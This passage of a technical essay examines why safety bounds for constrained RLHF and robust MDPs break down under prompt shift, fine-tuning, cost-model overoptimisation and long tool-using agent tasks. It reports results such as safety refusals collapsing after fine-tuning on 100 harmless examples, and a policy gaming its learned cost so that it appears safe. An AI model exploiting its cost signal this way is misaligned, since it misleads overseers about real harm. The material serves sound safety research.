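A final check would make up for failures of the search by replacing any finished response that exceeds the budget with a fixed refusal known to have a low cost. Every response would then stay within the budget, without a critic or a theorem. But this guarantee, like the one Ji and colleagues prove, covers only the cost model's score. If the cost model were as accurate as the one in CS-RLHF, people would still judge about 6% of the accepted responses unsafe on prompts like those in that paper's test.

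## When use differs from training

Every bound so far holds for particular prompts, a particular policy and a particular cost. But people send a chatbot prompts that weren't in its training data, companies fine-tune models, and a cost model may misjudge the responses that training makes common. In any of these cases, a model that was safe can become unsafe even though the theorem is still true.

### Different prompts

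Let C(x) be the policy's expected cost on prompt x. Let p(x) be the probability of that prompt in training and q(x) its probability in use. The expected cost in use is

Σₓ q(x) C(x) = Σₓ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × C(x).

If no prompt becomes more than W times as common, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is at most W. When costs can't be negative, this gives

**expected cost in use ≤ W × expected cost in training.**

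With W = 10, a failure rate of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.01. With W = 1,000, the bound is 1, and a real chatbot could reach that. Suppose it always fails on one in a thousand of the prompts seen in training and never on the others. A user who sends only the failing prompts makes them 1,000 times as common as they were in training and gets a harmful response every time.

If the chatbot instead failed at random, with probability 0.001 on every prompt, changing the prompts would not change its failure rate. A test with one response per prompt can't distinguish these two chatbots, because both fail about 10 times in 10,000. To tell them apart, the developer has to sample more responses to the prompts on which the chatbot failed.

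The bound can fail when some costs are negative. The chatbot with a cost of −1 on 90% of prompts and 9 on the other 10% has an average cost of 0, so the bound is 0 whatever W is, but a user who sends only the bad prompts gets an average cost of 9. Adding 1 to every cost fixes this. The average is then 1 and W is 10 for this user, so the bound is 10, which is 9 on the original scale.

W is infinite if people send prompts that had no chance of appearing in training, perhaps because they are in another language. Even then, if costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected cost rises by at most ρ, the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions. For example, if 1% of a chatbot's traffic comes from users who send only failing prompts, the overall failure rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. The overall rate may look acceptable even though those users get only harmful responses.

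Limiting the whole distribution of costs doesn't remove the problem. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on the average with stochastic dominance over a reference model, so the trained model may not exceed any given cost more often than the reference model does. The method was more robust in tests of harmlessness on unfamiliar data. But a model could fail on half as many training prompts as the reference model and still fail on some that the reference model handles safely, which would make it worse for anyone who sends those prompts.

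### Constraints that hold in a range of environments

In a robust CMDP, the designer allows for this change by choosing an uncertainty set of transition probabilities around those of a simulator. The policy must meet the constraint under the worst of them. For the factory arm, the set might include probabilities for motors that slip slightly more often than in the simulator.

In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) prove that about |S||A|H⁵/ε² samples from the simulator are enough to learn a policy whose worst-case violation is below ε. With 20 states (|S|), 5 actions (|A|), 5 steps (H) and ε = 0.1, this is about 31 million samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They track the remaining cost budget as part of the state, because the best action in a robust constrained MDP can depend on how much cost the policy has already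 incurred.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, known costs, and an environment that can vary independently for each state and action. It also assumes that some policy keeps the total cost within the threshold in every possible run, not just on average. How demanding this last assumption is depends on how the designer measures the environment's distance from the simulator.

With total variation, the worst case can move a little probability to any state. If one state is "a person is trapped" and its cost alone exceeds the threshold, no policy satisfies the assumption, even if the arm could never reach that state from where it is. A set based on KL divergence allows only transitions that the simulator allows. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but it excludes real transitions that the simulator never produces. The number of samples also gains a factor of 1/(ρζ)²,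 where ρ is now the radius of the KL set and ζ is the smallest positive transition probability. At ρ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.001, that factor is 100 million.

In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, the violation bound has one term that shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds and another that is proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. More training doesn't reduce the second term. An earlier version of the paper left it out, and the error was found in a discussion on the review site OpenReview. The theorem also assumes that worst-case values are estimated accurately and that every policy, in its worst case, visits every state with at least some minimum probability.

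The method did help in a small grid world where moves always succeeded during training but could slip in the test. The non-robust algorithm learned the shortest path, which was dangerous in slippery conditions, while the robust one learned a longer, safer path. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a different algorithm and gives a regret bound that shrinks as T^(−1/3) when the learner estimates values from samples.

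### Robust learning from preferences

For a chatbot that gives a single response, the uncertain part of the environment is the prompt. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) train against every data distribution within a total variation distance ρ of the original. For each batch, their algorithm finds the permitted reweighting under which the current model performs worst, then takes a training step on the reweighted batch. They apply this to the reward model and the policy, and give a version for direct preference optimization.

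The theory assumes that rewards are linear in known features, as SACPO's theory does, and that the policy has a similar log-linear form. It also assumes a coverage condition, which limits how much more probability the best policy can give to a response than the current policy does. The theorems bound the worst-case training loss and the worst-case reward, but not constraint violation.

In experiments with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, robust training on one preference dataset made reward models more accurate on other datasets on average, with a marked gain on reasoning. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses changes in people's preferences and presents two algorithms with guarantees.

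A developer can roughly approximate a robust constraint without any of these algorithms. Changing a share ρ of the prompts raises the average cost by at most ρ times the range of costs, so lowering the threshold by that amount is enough. If average costs per prompt lie between −20 and 20 and ρ = 0.1, the threshold drops from 0 to −4. The first-round Safe RLHF model, which averaged −12.50 in the test by Peng and colleagues, would pass easily. It would still pass at ρ = 0.3, though only according to the cost model.

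### Further training changes the policy

A guarantee applies to one set of weights. Fine-tuning produces a new policy π′, which the old theorem does not cover unless something limits the change.

Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1. On a given prompt, the expected cost changes by the sum of (π′(y|x) − π(y|x)) c(x, y) over all responses. The increase is largest when every response that became more likely costs 1 and every other response costs 0, and it then equals the total variation between the two policies. Averaging over prompts and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

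**|C(π′) − C(π)| ≤ √(KL(π′‖π)/2).**

At a KL divergence of 0.02, the cost can change by at most 0.1. At a divergence of 10, the bound is 2.2, which is vacuous because the cost can never change by more than 1.

For rare failures, a sharper bound is available. If the failure rate moves from p to q, the KL divergence must be at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If a model fails once in a thousand times, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise its failure rate to at most about 0.012, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound of 0.101. A divergence of 6.9 can make the model fail every time.

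Both bounds depend on the divergence on the prompts where safety matters. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* for a model that starts out perfectly aligned. They define its loss of alignment as the drop in the average log-probability of the desired responses, and prove that this equals the KL divergence from the old model to the new one on the alignment prompts. A company that fine-tunes a maths tutor and monitors the divergence only on maths prompts does not learn how the model now responds to requests for weapons. It could instead sample the old model's responses to harmful prompts and compare the probabilities the two models give them.

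Springer and colleagues also explain why damage might appear suddenly. In their theory, only a few directions in the space of weights strongly affect safety. Fine-tuning may start at right angles to these directions, but the gradient turns as the weights move and bends the path towards them. The distance moved in the sensitive directions then grows like t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, or like t⁴, so doubling a short training run multiplies the damage by 16.

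The paper calls the damage inevitable, but that holds only if fine-tuning bends the path of the weights toward the sensitive directions. Checking this directly takes too much computation for a large model, so the experiments used a simpler score for how much the change in weights overlaps with those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the more damaging datasets from the benign ones. It didn't work well for LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights.

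### A hundred ordinary examples

The loss of safety can be very large. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it complied with none of the harmful requests in their test. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary, harmless instruction examples. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests afterwards, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

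| Extra safety training | Before | After 100 examples | After 100, with LoRA | After 5,000, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

If the true rate behind the reported 0% were one in a thousand, a rise to 85.7% would require a KL divergence of at least 5.5 on the harmful prompts. No bound that assumes a small change in the policy could have covered this fine-tuning. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 66% to 52%, so fine-tuning had changed it considerably in other ways.

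Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues argue that the model still detects harmful requests, but that this detection no longer leads to a refusal. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activity at the start of a response with that of the safe model, they restored 97% of its original preference for refusing over complying.

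The held-out test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* would detect a change of this size, but only if the company that fine-tunes the model reruns it, because the original developer's result no longer applies after fine-tuning.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Some kinds of further training seem to do much less damage. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model a reward of 1 when a program confirms that its answer is correct, as in mathematics or coding, and 0 otherwise. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), an Amazon study by Cho, Song and colleagues, analyses how RLVR affects safety.

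They treat each response as following one of finitely many paths, each with its own probability of being correct and of being safe. The ideal trained model is again a reweighted reference model, here with weights exp(success/β). The change in the average safety is then exactly

Cov(safety, exp(success/β)) / E[exp(success/β)],

where both averages are over the original model's paths. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If unsafe shortcuts helped code to pass its tests, the covariance would be negative and training would make the model less safe.

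Cho and colleagues bound the worst-case change by √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the trained and original models. This bound is often vacuous. Their runs used a β of 0.001 or less, so if every path either always or never succeeds, the ideal model answers correctly almost every time. If the original model succeeds with probability p, χ² is then about 1/p − 1, so the bound exceeds 1 for any p below one half. At p = 0.1, the bound is 3.

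A more basic difficulty is that the training objective averages only over the training prompts. If these are all maths problems, the objective doesn't determine the ideal policy on harmful requests. If harmful requests were included and always earned zero reward, the ideal policy would respond to them as the model did before training. Without them, any stability in those responses comes from how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

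The experiments used 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The RLVR average includes some increases. The following results are for BeaverTails, the largest dataset.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
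| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (two runs) | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, maths (two models) | 9.9% | 27.5% and 50.3% |

The improvement comes from a maths model that was very unsafe to begin with. Every other model became slightly more harmful on these prompts, and the increase for the 32B model is too large to be explained by sampling error.

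RLVR was still far less damaging than supervised fine-tuning, but it changed the 32B model much less. With RLVR, the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose only from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A fairer comparison would match the methods on how much the model learned. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists other side effects, such as models declining to answer less often and longer reasoning that leaves more room for unsafe content. It adds that these effects are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

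### When training exploits the cost model

Even with the same prompts and weights, the learned cost can stop measuring harm. Mandal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training kept raising the learned reward while the true reward fell, a problem known as overoptimisation. The same can happen to a cost, because training favours responses with low cost scores, and a response can score low either because it is harmless or because the cost model underestimates its harm.

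A simple model shows how much of an improvement may be illusory. Suppose the true cost of the reference model's responses has variance τ² and the cost model's error has variance σ². Both follow normal distributions, independently of each other and of the reward. The reweighted reference model multiplies each probability by exp(−λ(true cost + error)/β). For normal distributions, this lowers the average true cost by λτ²/β and the average measured cost by λ(τ² + σ²)/β. Only a fraction

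τ²/(τ² + σ²)

of the measured improvement is real. With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and τ = σ = 0.5, the measured cost falls by 5 and the true cost by 2.5. A model that started at 5 would appear to meet a threshold of 0 exactly while violating it by 2.5.

In this model, the true cost at least keeps falling. But if large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, a few badly misjudged responses can dominate the policy's output, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response whose learned cost was 10 too low.

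Peng and colleagues' results for Alpaca-7B fit this pattern. Safe RLHF cut the share of unsafe responses by a factor of six when measured with its own cost model, but only by about a third when measured with GPT-4, although the two evaluations used different prompts.

New prompts make the problem worse. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) notes that a policy can fail on an unfamiliar type of prompt because the reward signal it was trained on doesn't generalise. To estimate the cost model's error, people have to judge responses from the finished model, because errors measured on the reference model's responses may be much smaller.

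Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against the worst cost function within a known distance of the estimated one. If the true cost function lies within that distance and the policy's worst-case cost meets the threshold, its true cost does too. But their theorems show only that training approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, and which may be neither optimal nor safe. The developer also has to know how wrong the cost model can be, and a large allowance for error may leave no useful policy, as with the pessimistic check for SACPO.

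### Agents that use tools

Like a robot, an agent that browses the web, edits files or sends emails faces unknown dynamics. Small risks at each step also add up over a long task.

The drift bound also weakens as the number of steps grows. The KL divergence between two policies over a whole task is the sum of their expected divergences at each step, because the environment's probabilities are the same for both and cancel. A divergence of 0.02 per step adds up to 4 over 200 steps, which raises the bound on the change in the probability of harm from 0.1 to 1.4. Keeping the bound at 0.1 over 200 steps would require a divergence of at most 0.0001 per step.

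Changes in the environment accumulate in a similar way. If the tools behave differently than in training with probability at most 1% at each step, the chance of any difference over 200 steps is at most 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the probability of harm can rise by up to 87 percentage points. The horizon can have an even larger effect on total costs, as in CPO's bound, which includes the factor (1 − γ)⁻².

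The robust theorem of Ganguly and Ghosh addresses unknown dynamics, but the H⁵/ε² term in its sample requirement is about 3 × 10¹³ samples for each state-action pair when H = 200 and ε = 0.1. For a web agent, every page it might see would be a separate state.

In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) model a language agent's task as a CMDP. Their system learns constraints, written as rules in ordinary language, from examples of good and bad behaviour, and translates them into costs. They tested it in a small text-based navigation task where the danger zones moved after training. They report fewer violations after the change, and none when they used the learned constraints to fine-tune a small language model. This is encouraging, but navigating around marked danger zones is much simpler than working on an office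 computer.

A stricter result in Ganguly and Ghosh's paper may be more useful for agents. If a program is given each action's cost and every state that could follow it, it can block any action after which the agent might be unable to stay within its budget. Every run then stays within the budget, however likely each of those states is. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so the guarantee also holds with new prompts and after further fine-tuning.

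A payment tool can refuse any purchase that exceeds the agent's remaining budget. The same approach works for other things software can count, such as deleted files or sent emails, but not for judging whether an email is harmful. It also requires that the agent always have a permitted action available, and stopping halfway isn't always safe, as with automated anaesthesia.
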